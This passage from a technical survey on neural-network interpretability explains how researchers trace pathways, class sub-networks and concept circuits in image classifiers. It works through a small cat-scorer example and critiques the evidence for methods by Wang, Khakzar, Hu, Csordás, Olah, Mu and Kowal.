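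The cat scorer suggests why. If all four gates start at 1, b2 is off, so changing the gate of a2 or b2 slightly has no effect on y. The penalty lowers both gates, but the gates of a1 and b1 stay up because the output must match. Suppose instead that the gates start at random values of 0.2 for a1, 0.9 for a2, and 0.8 for b1 and b2. The input to b2 is then 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5, so b2 is on, and y is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. To bring y back up to 1, the search should move toward the whiskers by raising the gate of a2 and lowering that of a1, because a1 now subtracts twice as much through b2 as it adds through b1.

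### Selecting units by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking the units by how much they contributed in the full network and keeping those at the top. They estimate the contribution cⱼ of a unit with activation aⱼ in two ways. One is activation times gradient, as in Zhang and colleagues' formula for part filters, but without the sign. The other is integrated gradients, applied to a layer's activations instead of the pixels. It scales the whole layer together from zero to its actual values and averages the gradient of the score S along the way:

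cⱼ = aⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂S(αa)/∂aⱼ dα

Here a is the list of all activations in the layer. The contributions in each layer add up to the difference between the score and what it would be with that layer's activations set to zero. This is the argument for ranking units from different layers in one list. The first estimate takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and Khakzar and colleagues used 50 steps for the second. Both estimates multiply by the activation, so a unit with zero activation always gets a contribution of zero.

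For the complete face, both estimates select a1 and b1. The table compares the estimates with two exact quantities they are meant to approximate. The Shapley value is the average that SHAP uses, computed here for the units of one layer instead of the input features.

| Measure of contribution | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, whole layer scaled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
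| Exact effect of removing the unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

In this case, the approximations identify the route better than the exact values do. Removing a1 has no effect on y because b2 turns on and compensates, and the Shapley value gives a2 half the credit for the same reason. The gradient avoids this because it measures only the effect of changes too small to turn b2 on. Integrated gradients avoids it because b2 stays off when a1 and a2 shrink in proportion. When applied to the pixels, integrated gradients gave the whiskers 2/3 of the score, because a1 has a bias of −1 and switches off while the face is still half visible. The result therefore depends on which layer is scaled, as well as on the baseline.

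A highly active channel may also contribute little to the prediction. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball, where the most active channel detected the ball, which is of little use for recognising a sheepdog. Like Wang's method, theirs tries to preserve the prediction with few channels, but it approximates the solution one layer at a time, using activation times gradient. With this method, the ball detector dropped out of the top five channels, which included detectors for a dog's ears and head. Another of the five responded to white stripes with dark borders, which seemed odd until Liu and colleagues looked at more sheepdogs and noticed the white stripe between the dogs' eyes. The method's stated goal does not rule out the dead-unit problem, but the approximation avoids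 it by giving zero importance to any channel with zero activation.

Qiu and colleagues' alternative needs less computation and also selects inputs by their contribution. It starts at the predicted class, ranks that unit's inputs by activation times weight, and keeps the smallest set whose products add up to at least half the unit's value. It then repeats this for each unit it has kept, down to the pixels. For the complete face, it would select b1, then a1, then only one ear, because a single ear adds 1 to a1, whose value is 1. But a face with one ear scores zero. The rule misses the second ear because it ignores the bias, which the inputs must overcome before a1 responds.

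A more general objection to leaving out dead units is that a unit's inactivity can affect the prediction. Khakzar and colleagues prove that a dead unit has a Shapley value of zero, but the proof uses zero as the replacement value, so removing the unit changes nothing by definition. For the face with only whiskers, (0, 0, 1), a1 is dead and y is 1. Replacing a1 with its average of 0.5 from the earlier example would turn b2 off and lower y to 0.5. The score was high partly because a1 was inactive, which a method that multiplies by the activation cannot capture. Leaving out dead units makes sense when asking which detected features supported a prediction, but not when the absence of a feature is part of the evidence.

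Khakzar and colleagues also checked their pathways visually, by synthesising images that maximise the class score while only the selected units can respond. For a photograph of figs, the pathways selected by contribution produced recognisable figs even when only 2% of the units were kept. Most of the pathways found by pruning produced something like noise, but those from Wang's method with gates starting at 1 did not. For a photograph of a bird, they visualised the top channel in the last convolutional layer. The channel ranked top by contribution detected the bird's eye, and the one ranked top by Wang's method detected feathers. These are a few examples judged by eye, and they share the weaknesses of all synthetic images, but they agree with the counts of dead units.

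### From the pathway back to pixels

A list of several hundred channels is hard to interpret, so Khakzar and colleagues convert the pathway into a saliency map. They hold every unit outside the pathway at the value it had for the photograph, so that it no longer changes with the pixels. They then take the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. This gradient, which they call the pathway gradient, passes only through the units in the pathway.

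The justification is a proof that the score is a linear function of the pixels in some region around the photograph. Because the frozen units keep their values, every selected unit starts with the same input as in the full network. That input is positive, since dead units are never selected. A selected unit switches off only when the pixels change enough to bring its input down to zero. For a unit with input z, the distance to that point is |z| / ‖∇z‖, where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the pixels. The smallest such distance among the selected units is the radius of the linear region.

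For the complete face, b2 has an input of −1 and a gradient of (−2, −2, 1), whose length is 3, so a change of only 1/3 could open b2 in the full scorer. With a2 and b2 frozen, the nearest switch is that of a1 or b1, at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the linear region is more than twice as large. The proof guarantees less than this example shows, because it gives no minimum size for the region. An ordinary ReLU network is also linear close to an image unless some unit's input is exactly zero.

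For the complete face, the pathway gradient is (1, 1, 0), the same as the plain gradient. The two differ for the face with faint ears, which is the input (0.6, 0.6, 1). Activation times gradient gives a2 a contribution of 1, b2 0.6, and a1 and b1 only 0.2 each. If we keep a2 and b2 and freeze the others, the pathway gradient is (0, 0, 1), while the plain gradient is (−1, −1, 1). The pathway map is easier to read because it shows only the whiskers, but it no longer shows that the faint ears were lowering the score.

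Khakzar and colleagues ran several standard tests on the maps. The maps changed, as they should, when the network's weights were random. The table gives the results of two other tests, where lower numbers are better. One deletes the least important pixels first and measures how much the output changes. The other is remove-and-retrain, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). The pathways come from the integrated-gradients ranking.

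| Map | Least important pixels deleted, ImageNet | Remove-and-retrain, CIFAR-10 | Remove-and-retrain, Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Pathway gradient, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The pathway gradient does far better than integrated gradients on pixels and about as well as Grad-CAM. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that this is because a unit responds to a whole group of related pixels. The smoothed version's lead means little, because blurry maps seem to score better on this benchmark. That also makes the unsmoothed version's tie with Grad-CAM more impressive, since its maps are much finer than Grad-CAM's.

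They conclude that these results also confirm the choice of pathway, but the evidence for this is only indirect. The tests delete pixels and don't use the channels once the map exists, and different pathways can lead to similar maps. Converting the pathway into a map also discards what made it different from a pixel-level explanation, because a map that highlights the whiskers doesn't show which units carried their signal.

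In *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) keep some of this information by making several maps for one photograph. Their program works backwards from the output and selects the units that most support the chosen class relative to other classes. Starting from different units in the last hidden layer gives separate pathways. For a photograph of a fox, one map highlighted the eyes and another an ear. The method also works for wrong answers. When VGG-16 labelled a mantis "prison", the map for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars.

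Lim and colleagues argue that combining all active paths can give conflicting information. In their example, with an input (x1, x2) of (1, 4), one path adds −x1 + x2 = 3 to the output and another adds −x1 − x2 + 4 = −1, so the effects of x2 cancel and the plain gradient with respect to x2 is zero. Their method would report only the first path, which supports the positive output. This explains more clearly why the output is positive, but a reader might wrongly conclude that raising x2 would raise the output. Showing both paths would be more faithful.

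On ten ImageNet classes, their maps scored highest in the test that added the most important pixels first, with 0.936 compared with 0.928 for the next best method. Two versions of integrated gradients did slightly better in the test that deleted the most important pixels first. These tests did not retrain the network, and they compared pixel rankings too.

### Critical paths in software testing

Programmers often check how much of a program their tests cover, for example by counting how many of its branches the tests run through. Neural networks have no written branches to count, so Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, use pathways instead. This also tests the pathways directly.

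Layer-wise relevance propagation scores units by passing the class score back through the network and dividing it among them, so that the shares in each layer add up to the score. The critical decision path for an image consists of the units with the largest shares in each layer, added in order until their total exceeds a set fraction of the score. The exact rule for dividing the score matters because one variant of relevance propagation gives the same maps for trained and random networks, as Khakzar and colleagues note.

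In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with the fraction set to 0.9, the path contained 17.9% of the units in an average layer. Setting these units to zero changed the predicted class for every training image, while setting the other units to zero changed it for only 0.1%. The paths were therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for the predictions. In a VGG-16 trained on ten ImageNet classes, the paths contained 41.1% of the units. Setting those to zero changed the predicted class for 99.3% of images, and setting the rest to zero changed it for 12.5%, so the units outside the path mattered more than in the CIFAR-10 network. Unlike Wang's gates, this test doesn't amplify the units it keeps to make up for the missing ones.

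Xie and colleagues also divided each path into five equal parts by relevance. In the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, removing the most relevant fifth changed 97.94% of predictions, while removing the least relevant fifth changed 22.64%. Both parts contain the same number of units, so the number removed can't explain the difference. In a 12-layer network for the same task, removing the most relevant fifth changed only 9.13% of predictions, while removing the whole path changed all of them. The rest of the path could evidently make up for most of the loss. Units outside a path can also compensate, so this test would miss the route through a1 and b1 in the cat scorer.

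To measure coverage, Xie and colleagues group the paths of the training images within each class and merge each group into one typical path. They then compare each test image's path, layer by layer, with the typical paths of its predicted class, and divide the possible degrees of similarity into 200 ranges. Coverage is the share of all these ranges that at least one test image falls into. A second version compares activations along the path instead of the units in it. The idea is that images with unusual paths trigger network behaviour that ordinary tests miss.

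Replacing up to 10% of a set of 1,000 test images with misclassified or adversarial ones generally raised coverage, and coverage rose more steadily than earlier measures did. The version that compares units also correlated with how evenly a test set's predictions were spread over the classes, averaging 0.61 for sets of 100 images and 0.87 for sets of 500. Part of this correlation is built in, because an image can only add to the coverage of its own predicted class. A test set whose images all get the same label therefore leaves every other class uncovered.

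The main drawback is the time it takes. Measuring the coverage of 1,000 images took between 9 and 120 seconds, depending on the network, while counting active units took between 1 and 30. It is also unclear how much coverage helps to find errors in practice. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) discusses Xie's measure among other coverage criteria and reports that using such criteria to decide which tests to run first is neither effective nor efficient. The measure has also remained mostly within image classification, where it began. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as a criterion for convolutional networks and leaves it out of its experiments on language models.

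## Does each class have its own sub-network?

The gates that Wang and colleagues found for single photographs grouped more clearly by class in deeper layers. If every class had its own pathway, people could study 1,000 pathways for ImageNet instead of tracing each photograph. Each pathway would have to recognise its own class and reject the others.

### One mask per class

Hu and colleagues look for these pathways with a method called neural architecture disentanglement. For each class, it gives every filter in a trained network a mask value μ between 0 and 1 and leaves the network's weights fixed. The aim is to keep the information that identifies the class and discard the rest between one layer and the next. In simplified form, the loss for a filter with activation r is

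β(μr)² + (r − μr)²

The first term penalises passing the activation on, and the second penalises changing it. The total loss sums these terms over all layers and adds a classification term, which is small when the masked network gives the class a high probability. After training, a filter belongs to the sub-network if its μ is above 0.5.

On their own, the layer terms would give every filter the same μ, because their minimum is at μ = 1/(1 + β) whatever the activation. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues set β to 4.5, so the minimum is at 0.18 and a filter drops out unless the classification term raises its μ. For ResNet-50 they set β to 0.02, so the minimum is at 0.98 and a filter stays unless the classification term lowers its μ. This makes it hard to compare the sizes of the two architectures' sub-networks.

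### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

Most ImageNet classes had an accuracy of 70–90% in the full networks and above 90% in their own sub-networks. On Places365, a dataset of scene images, accuracy rose from mostly 40–70% to above 90%. Hu and colleagues conclude that a network can be divided by class.

A mask can produce the same increase without revealing any division. Suppose a network uses a pointed-ear filter as its "cat" score and a long-snout filter as its "dog" score, and a mask for "cat" keeps only the ear filter.

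| Image | Ear filter | Snout filter | Full network | With the "cat" mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat | cat |
| Long-nosed cat | 0.5 | 0.6 | dog | cat |
| Typical dog | 0.2 | 0.9 | dog | cat |

The mask corrects the mistake on the second cat, but only because it makes the network classify every image as a cat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their sub-networks can output their own class for any image. They train each mask only on images of its own class, so the loss doesn't penalize this. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) describes the same problem. After its method removes the parts for the other classes, what remains acts as a single-class classifier, so the method has to add back some of the other classes' inputs.

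A mask trained on one class may also lose evidence against similar classes. *What is Missing?* (2026) found that channels that matter for a particular ImageNet class often also encode the absence of features of closely related classes. The analysis rests on visual examples, but the pattern recurred across several channels.

Mask training can create an ability that the network never had. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) applied masks to untrained networks with random weights and reached 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%. According to *Slot Machines* (2021), *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) found a sub-network of an untrained ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. These masks select from millions of individual weights, while a mask for VGG-16 selects from only 4,224 filters and so has much less room to create a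 new ability. Still, a mask that performs a task does not prove that the network had a separate part for it.

### Where the classes separate

Hu and colleagues also compared the classes' sub-networks, a test that doesn't depend on how accurate the sub-networks are. For each layer, they measured the overlap between two classes' filters as intersection over union, the ratio used in Network Dissection. In VGG-16, the average overlap was above roughly 90% in the first seven layers and lower after that. In ResNet-50, it began to fall in the fourth layer and was lowest between the 11th and 14th. They take this to mean that classes share filters that detect edges and colours, but use different filters once the network combines edges and colours into parts of objects.

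Overlap also depends on how many filters the masks keep. Two random selections that each keep 95% of a layer overlap by 0.95/1.05, or about 90%, so the high figure for early layers may only mean that the masks drop few filters there. Chance could also explain some of the differences between classes, since each mask starts from random values and trains for only 20 iterations. Training a second mask for the same class would show how much masks vary by chance. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which extracts class circuits from a vision transformer, reports that two identical runs differed in about 3% of their decisions about which components to keep. It also trains each circuit on equal numbers of images from the class and from other classes, which removes the main weakness of Hu's masks.

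To check whether a sub-network distinguishes its class from others, Hu and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into one image and gave it to the sub-network for one of those classes. They marked the most active 5% of positions in the feature maps and measured the hit rate, the share that fell on the photograph of that class. They repeated the test 1,000 times with random classes. In the full network, the shares for the four photographs add up to 100%, so the average hit rate is 25%.

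In VGG-16, the hit rate began to rise in the eighth layer and was highest in the last two. In ResNet-50, it peaked in the 16th layer, before the last one. Hu and colleagues attribute this to skip connections, which VGG-16 lacks. These connections carry a layer's input past the layers that follow, so information extracted in the middle of the network can reach the output without every later layer repeating it. In DenseNet-121, where skip connections link each layer to many others, the hit rate rose gradually but was never high. DARTS-Net, whose connections were chosen by an automatic search, had high hit rates in its 12th and 15th layers on ImageNet but did poorly on Places365.

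The hit rate is better evidence than the accuracy, because a sub-network that responded equally to everything would score 25%. But it only measures where the selected filters respond. A sub-network could respond most strongly to the goldfish in a combined image and still classify a picture of a mobile phone as a goldfish.

### Classes that the network confuses

Hu and colleagues next asked whether a network tends to confuse classes whose sub-networks are similar. The table shows the average percentage overlap between the correct class's sub-network and those of other classes on ImageNet, along with the corresponding gap on Places365.

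| Network | Classes it was mistaken for | All other classes | Gap | Gap on Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.59 | 73.74 | 4.85 | 3.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.38 | 57.09 | 2.29 | 5.15 |
| DenseNet-121 | 53.35 | 51.41 | 1.94 | 1.93 |
| DARTS-Net | 60.02 | 52.97 | 7.05 | 5.99 |

The gap is positive in all eight cases, but it is small compared with what any two classes share. The sub-networks closest to that of the bulbul, a songbird, were those of the coucal, robin and jay. These birds look alike, which could explain both the shared filters and the mistakes, so the table does not show that sharing filters causes errors.

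*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to a causal test because it compares ordinary images with versions altered to change the prediction. In networks with standard training, altering the images increased the overlap between the active paths of different classes. The tests used pairs of classes from simple datasets of digit and clothing images.

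### Testing a class pathway on other images

Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already tested class pathways on images of other classes, using a VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each class, they ranked filters by average activation multiplied by the size of the class score's gradient. They kept the top 10% (about 52 of 512) in each of the last six convolutional layers, and all the filters in earlier layers. They set the output layer's biases to zero and did not retrain the network.

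On average, the resulting networks recognised 98.6% of the images of their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others, so they do not simply accept every image. They are still poor detectors when images of other classes are more common. With 1,000 images from each of ten classes, a network with these average rates would correctly accept about 986 images and wrongly accept about 990.

Yu and colleagues did not try 52 random filters per layer for comparison. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), which studies an audio classifier, did include a random control. Silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz had a clearly targeted effect, while silencing random neurons had smaller effects scattered across genres.

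Qiu and colleagues also chose connections by their contribution, then merged the paths of all the training images in a class to form its pathway. In LeNet, a small network for reading digits, two classes shared about half their connections on average. On ImageNet, related classes shared more than unrelated ones. This supports Hu's finding that pathways reflect similarity between classes, and does so without mask training.

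### Networks trained to choose a path

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling*, object to explaining a network one filter at a time because this ignores the relationships between filters. They instead study calculation paths, the combinations of filters used for an image across all layers. An ordinary network runs every filter on every image, so they add a small module to each layer except the first and last. The module selects which filters to run based on the layer's input.

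They then train the network with three additional losses. The first rewards choices of filters from which the image's class can be predicted, the second makes each filter's response match how it is chosen, and the third limits the number of filters chosen. VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 71.59% to 71.51%, while ResNet-18's fell from 69.76% to 67.62%.

Li and colleagues identified the filters for a concept by covering it in the image and recording which filters the network stopped using. Covering a car's wheels switched off three filters in the 12th layer of VGG-16, each of which had responded to a different part of the wheel. One of them also switched off for bicycles and motorcycles. In ResNet-18, such groups matched labelled concepts about three times as well as single filters did, which agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's results for combinations within one layer.

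At each layer, they also grouped the paths of eight image categories. In VGG-16, artefacts and animals took the same path until the seventh layer, and dog breeds separated only after the ninth. The class-label loss also applied to the early layers, so their shared paths are good evidence that their filters serve many classes. This agrees with Hu's results, where the hit rate rose from the eighth layer, and with Yu's decision to select filters only from the eighth layer onwards.

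The separation in later layers is weaker evidence, because training produced much of it. A ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 with all three losses used about 30% of its filters for some images but not others. Without the class-label loss, that share was at most 0.3%. Accuracy was about 93% either way. The paths describe the modified network, and the original may not have been organised the same way.

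### Pathways that transfer within a class

A class pathway should also work on images other than those used to find it. In *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a second network that takes an image classifier's activations and selects a pathway for each image. For each class, they then kept the units that appeared in many of its images' pathways and applied this shared pathway to other images of the class.

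The table shows their results for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The first column of numbers gives the average overlap between the pathways of two images of the same class, and the second gives the accuracy of class pathways built from a fifth of the images. The full network's accuracy is 77.46%.

| How the pathways were chosen | Overlap within a class | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.85% | 99.12% |
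| Integrated gradients on units | 10.25% | 99.97% |
| Wang's gates, starting at 1 | 15.64% | 81.86% |
| Wang's gates, random start | 8.95% | 100% |
| Lin's second network | 17.99% | 100% |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the pathways beat the full network because they leave out noisy units. A simpler explanation is that a class pathway outputs its class for almost any image, as Hu's sub-networks can, and the test used only images of that class. The full network mislabels more than a fifth of these images, and a pathway that labels them all correctly cannot explain those errors. The randomly initialized gates also reach 100% with the lowest overlap in the table, so success at transfer does not depend on finding units that a class reliably uses.

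On ImageNet, Lin's pathways overlapped by about 60% within a class, compared with 19% for Wang's gates in AlexNet and 27% in VGG-11. But accuracy after transfer fell to nearly zero for every method when the shared pathway was limited to units found in more than 30 or 40% of a class's pathways. The classifiers had also trained on the same shrunken images used to test them, so these figures are weak evidence about new photographs. The high overlap may come partly from the second network, which is designed to use class information from deep layers to select units in early ones.

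### Removing what only one class needs

The strongest evidence for class-specific parts comes from removing them. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained masks over individual weights instead of filters. They trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten others on nine classes each, leaving out a different class each time. Training penalized each mask for every weight it kept, which removed the weights that the remaining nine classes did not need. The output layer always used the mask trained on all ten classes, so the omitted class kept its final connections.

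Accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hu's accuracy test could not show this kind of selective damage.

The result may still overstate the separation. The nine-class images contain no aeroplanes, so training can also remove weights just because they cause false "airplane" answers. The effect also depends on how the network was trained. In the small network, the falls were roughly 30 to 40% smaller without dropout, which randomly silences units during training.

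Separate sets of weights can also perform the same computation. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Removing the weights for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair to 2% but left accuracy on the second at 100%, so the network had learned addition twice. Each class in a classifier has its own output, and the weights for two classes could similarly contain copies of the same detector.

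Ordinary networks look much less divided by class at the level of filters. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examined class modules that an earlier method had extracted from four trained networks. The modules kept 56.8% of the filters on average, and two modules overlapped by 0.58, compared with about 0.40 for random selections of the same size.

Both results can be true, because a filter can serve many classes while some of its connections serve only one. Csordás and colleagues make this point by comparing units to wires that different computations can share. This is a reason to look for class pathways among connections, as Żukowska and colleagues did in vision transformers. They extracted a circuit for every ImageNet class. In one of their two models, the circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. Randomly chosen connections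 did far worse.

Training can also produce the class separation that ordinary filters lack. Qi and colleagues added losses that favour using the same filters within a class and different filters between classes. The resulting modules kept 14.6% of the filters and had an overlap of 0.22, while accuracy fell by 1.13 percentage points. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) obtained specialised modules without reducing accuracy by making them compete during training, but left connected chains of modules across layers to future work.

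## How are the steps along a path given meanings?

A pathway for "car" shows which filters matter to the car score, but not what each filter detects or how the early filters help to activate the later ones. Researchers call a pathway a circuit once they have interpreted its units and connections. Filter descriptions and concept vectors can supply names such as "wheel" and "car", but further evidence is needed to show that the network uses wheels to detect cars.

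### Circuits traced by hand

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced circuits in InceptionV1 by reading its weights. A weight in a deep layer is hard to interpret without knowing what the earlier filter detects, so they first described the filters using synthetic images, photographs and test drawings.

They then looked at the weights between pairs of filters, which often form a 5-by-5 grid. A positive weight means that the earlier filter raises the later one's activation when it responds at that position, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. One filter in a middle layer responds to cars. It takes input from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and its weights favour windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. A simplified version with two detectors and two positions shows how to read such weights:

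| Earlier filter | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 1 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 1 |

Windows above wheels give 1 + 1 = 2. Wheels above windows give −2, which the ReLU changes to zero. The weights therefore show that the windows must be above the wheels, which a list of active filters would not show.

Each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation, placed along the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The network also has separate filters for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. These two groups inhibit each other over three layers, and then a later filter responds to either.

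Stories like this are easy to make up, so Olah and colleagues stress that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. The group also wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of units in five layers without any training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the resulting curve detectors responded similarly to the ones the network had learned, over a range of sizes and orientations.

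Rebuilding a detector is stronger evidence than ablation, because a wrong account of the weights would be unlikely to produce a working copy. But the copy leaves out many smaller weights found in the natural curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues do not understand what those weights do.

Tracing circuits by hand also takes thousands of hours. According to Olah's talk, the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. Mixed filters make the deeper layers harder to understand. For instance, right after the car detector, the network spreads the car signal over several filters that mainly detect dogs. If a filter with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single set of weights stands for 25 possible links.

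### What a link between two concepts can mean

Automatic methods score each link instead of having a person read the weights. A correlation score measures whether two activations change together across images. An influence score uses gradients to estimate how much one activation contributes to another. An intervention score measures how changing one activation affects the other.

The cat scorer shows how much these can differ. On each of three example faces, the ears and whiskers are all equally visible, at 0.5 on the first, 0.6 on the second and 1 on the third.

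| Visibility | a1 (ears) | a2 (whiskers) | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From each face to the next, a1, a2 and b1 rise and b2 falls. The next table gives three scores for each of the four possible links. The correlation uses all three faces, and the other two scores use the complete face.

| Link | Size of rank correlation | Activation times gradient | Fall in the later unit when the earlier one is set to zero |
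|---|---|---|---|
| a1 → b1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 → b1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 → b2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a2 → b2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Correlation gives all four links the highest possible score, even though the scorer has no connection from a2 to b1. The gradient score correctly rules out that link but doesn't show that a1 holds b2 at 0. Only the intervention shows this, because removing a1 raises b2 from 0 to 1.

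### ConceptFlow: links from correlation

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) use two lists of concepts that they labelled themselves. One has 21 concepts for handwritten digits, at three levels: strokes, local shapes such as corners, and the ten digits. The other has 49 concepts for photographs of ten kinds of animal, ranging from colours and textures to body parts, habits and the animals' names. The networks are small. A three-layer network with 256 filters sorts digits into even and odd with 99.6% accuracy, and a five-layer one with 384 filters sorts animals into carnivores and herbivores with 83.9% accuracy.

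To score a filter, the method makes a picture of the pattern the filter captures, lays it over an input image and runs the network on the result. An attention module, trained along with the network, then distributes attention over the listed concepts. The scores therefore measure how the whole network responds to the altered image, rather than how active the filter was on the original.

The method then compares two filters in neighbouring layers. It ranks n images by the earlier filter's score for concept i, ranks them again by the later filter's score for concept j, and computes Spearman's rank correlation:

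ρᵢⱼ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an image's two ranks, and the sum runs over all images. The method draws a link from i to j if the absolute value of ρᵢⱼ is above a threshold. Both concepts must also be among the top-scoring concepts for their filters (the top 7 of 21 for digits and the top 15 of 49 for animals).

Finally, the method turns each concept's correlations into shares that add up to one:

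Tᵢⱼ = |ρᵢⱼ| / Σₜ |ρᵢₜ|

Mu and colleagues describe Tᵢⱼ as the probability that concept i turns into concept j, but dividing by the total hides how weak the correlations are. If a concept has only two possible successors, each with a correlation of 0.1, Tᵢⱼ is 0.5 for both.

For the digit 7, the method found that "vertical stroke" and "curve" led to "cornered shape", which led to "digit 7". Mu and colleagues say this mirrors how people recognise digits by combining simple shapes. However, a curve is not an obvious part of a 7, and the correlation can't show that the network made the cornered shape out of the curve. The scoring may also create links, because attention has a fixed total. When "digit 7" gets more, other concepts must get less, and the method counts that fall as a link because it ignores the sign of ρ.

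Mu and colleagues list faithfulness as a property of their method, but they prove only that if Tᵢⱼ is above a small threshold, concept i is among the earlier filter's top concepts and concept j is among the later filter's. This follows directly from how they select concepts. It would be equally true of the whiskers in a2 and the ears in b1, which have no connection.

Their ablation test is more informative. They removed connections between filters by setting the weights to zero. When they removed connections that had a conceptual link, accuracy on digits fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, after close to 30% of the connections were gone. When they instead removed connections without such a link, accuracy was still around 60% after nearly 95% of those were gone. The network seems to need the conceptually linked connections. But the test only removes weights, so the result would be the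 same if every concept had the wrong name.

On animals, removing conceptual links lowered accuracy to as little as 40%, while other kinds of pruning lowered it to about 60%. The two classes are split 60 to 40, so a network that gives the same answer for every picture would score either 60% or 40%, depending on the answer. This is a simpler possible explanation than that of Mu and colleagues, who see a result below chance as evidence that they had disrupted the network's reasoning.

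### Visual Concept Connectome: links from gradients

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, discover concepts without a list. For one class, their method works as follows:

1. Start at the deepest chosen layer and divide each photograph into regions with similar activations. Divide those regions again using the next layer down, and continue to the earliest chosen layer.
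2. Cut out each region, enlarge it and run it through the network on its own. At each layer, group regions with similar activations. The average of each group is a concept.
3. For a pair of concepts in different layers, compute a concept vector for the earlier one, as in TCAV. For every region in the later group, use the gradient to check whether a small step along this vector would bring the later activations closer to that group's average.
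4. Score the link by the share of regions for which it would. As in TCAV, this share ignores the size of the effect.

For the class "tow truck", a connectome of VGG-16 shows wheels and asphalt combining into "wheel on the road" in the middle layers. In the last layer, both the truck and its surroundings contribute strongly to the class score. Across several networks, the number of concepts peaked at about 20 per class around a third of the way through the network, then fell to about two, usually the object and its background. A connectome of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, but one that covers every layer takes 36 hours. At that rate, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take one graphics processor about four years.

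Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by ablation. In 50 ImageNet classes, they subtracted a discovered concept from the activations at each of four layers, in increasing amounts. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted a random direction. This is a weak comparison because a random direction may not resemble any activation that the network produces. The average of a random group of regions would have been a harder test.

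The evaluation averaged the link scores along all the paths from a concept to the class, without removing any links, and compared the result with the class scores that the concept's regions produced on their own. The two were positively correlated in VGG-16 and in a vision transformer. This supports the link scores as a group, but a concept could have the right average even if the scores along some of its paths were wrong.

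The method can also suggest why a network made a mistake. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a tricycle "rickshaw". Kowal and colleagues compared regions of the photograph with the connectomes of both classes. The wheel and handlebar matched tricycle concepts, while the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second of the four layers onwards. They say this may have caused the error. Covering the hood and running the network again would be a simple check.

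### Interlayer Concept Graph: tracing concepts in one photograph

A connectome describes a class, so it can miss what is unusual about one image. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) build a graph for a single image from concepts that all classes share. They treat the activations of all the channels at each position in a layer as one vector. They collect 50,000 vectors per layer, one per image, and cluster them into eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels. They express each vector in a new image as a weighted combination of a few concepts, much as a sparse autoencoder does with its features.

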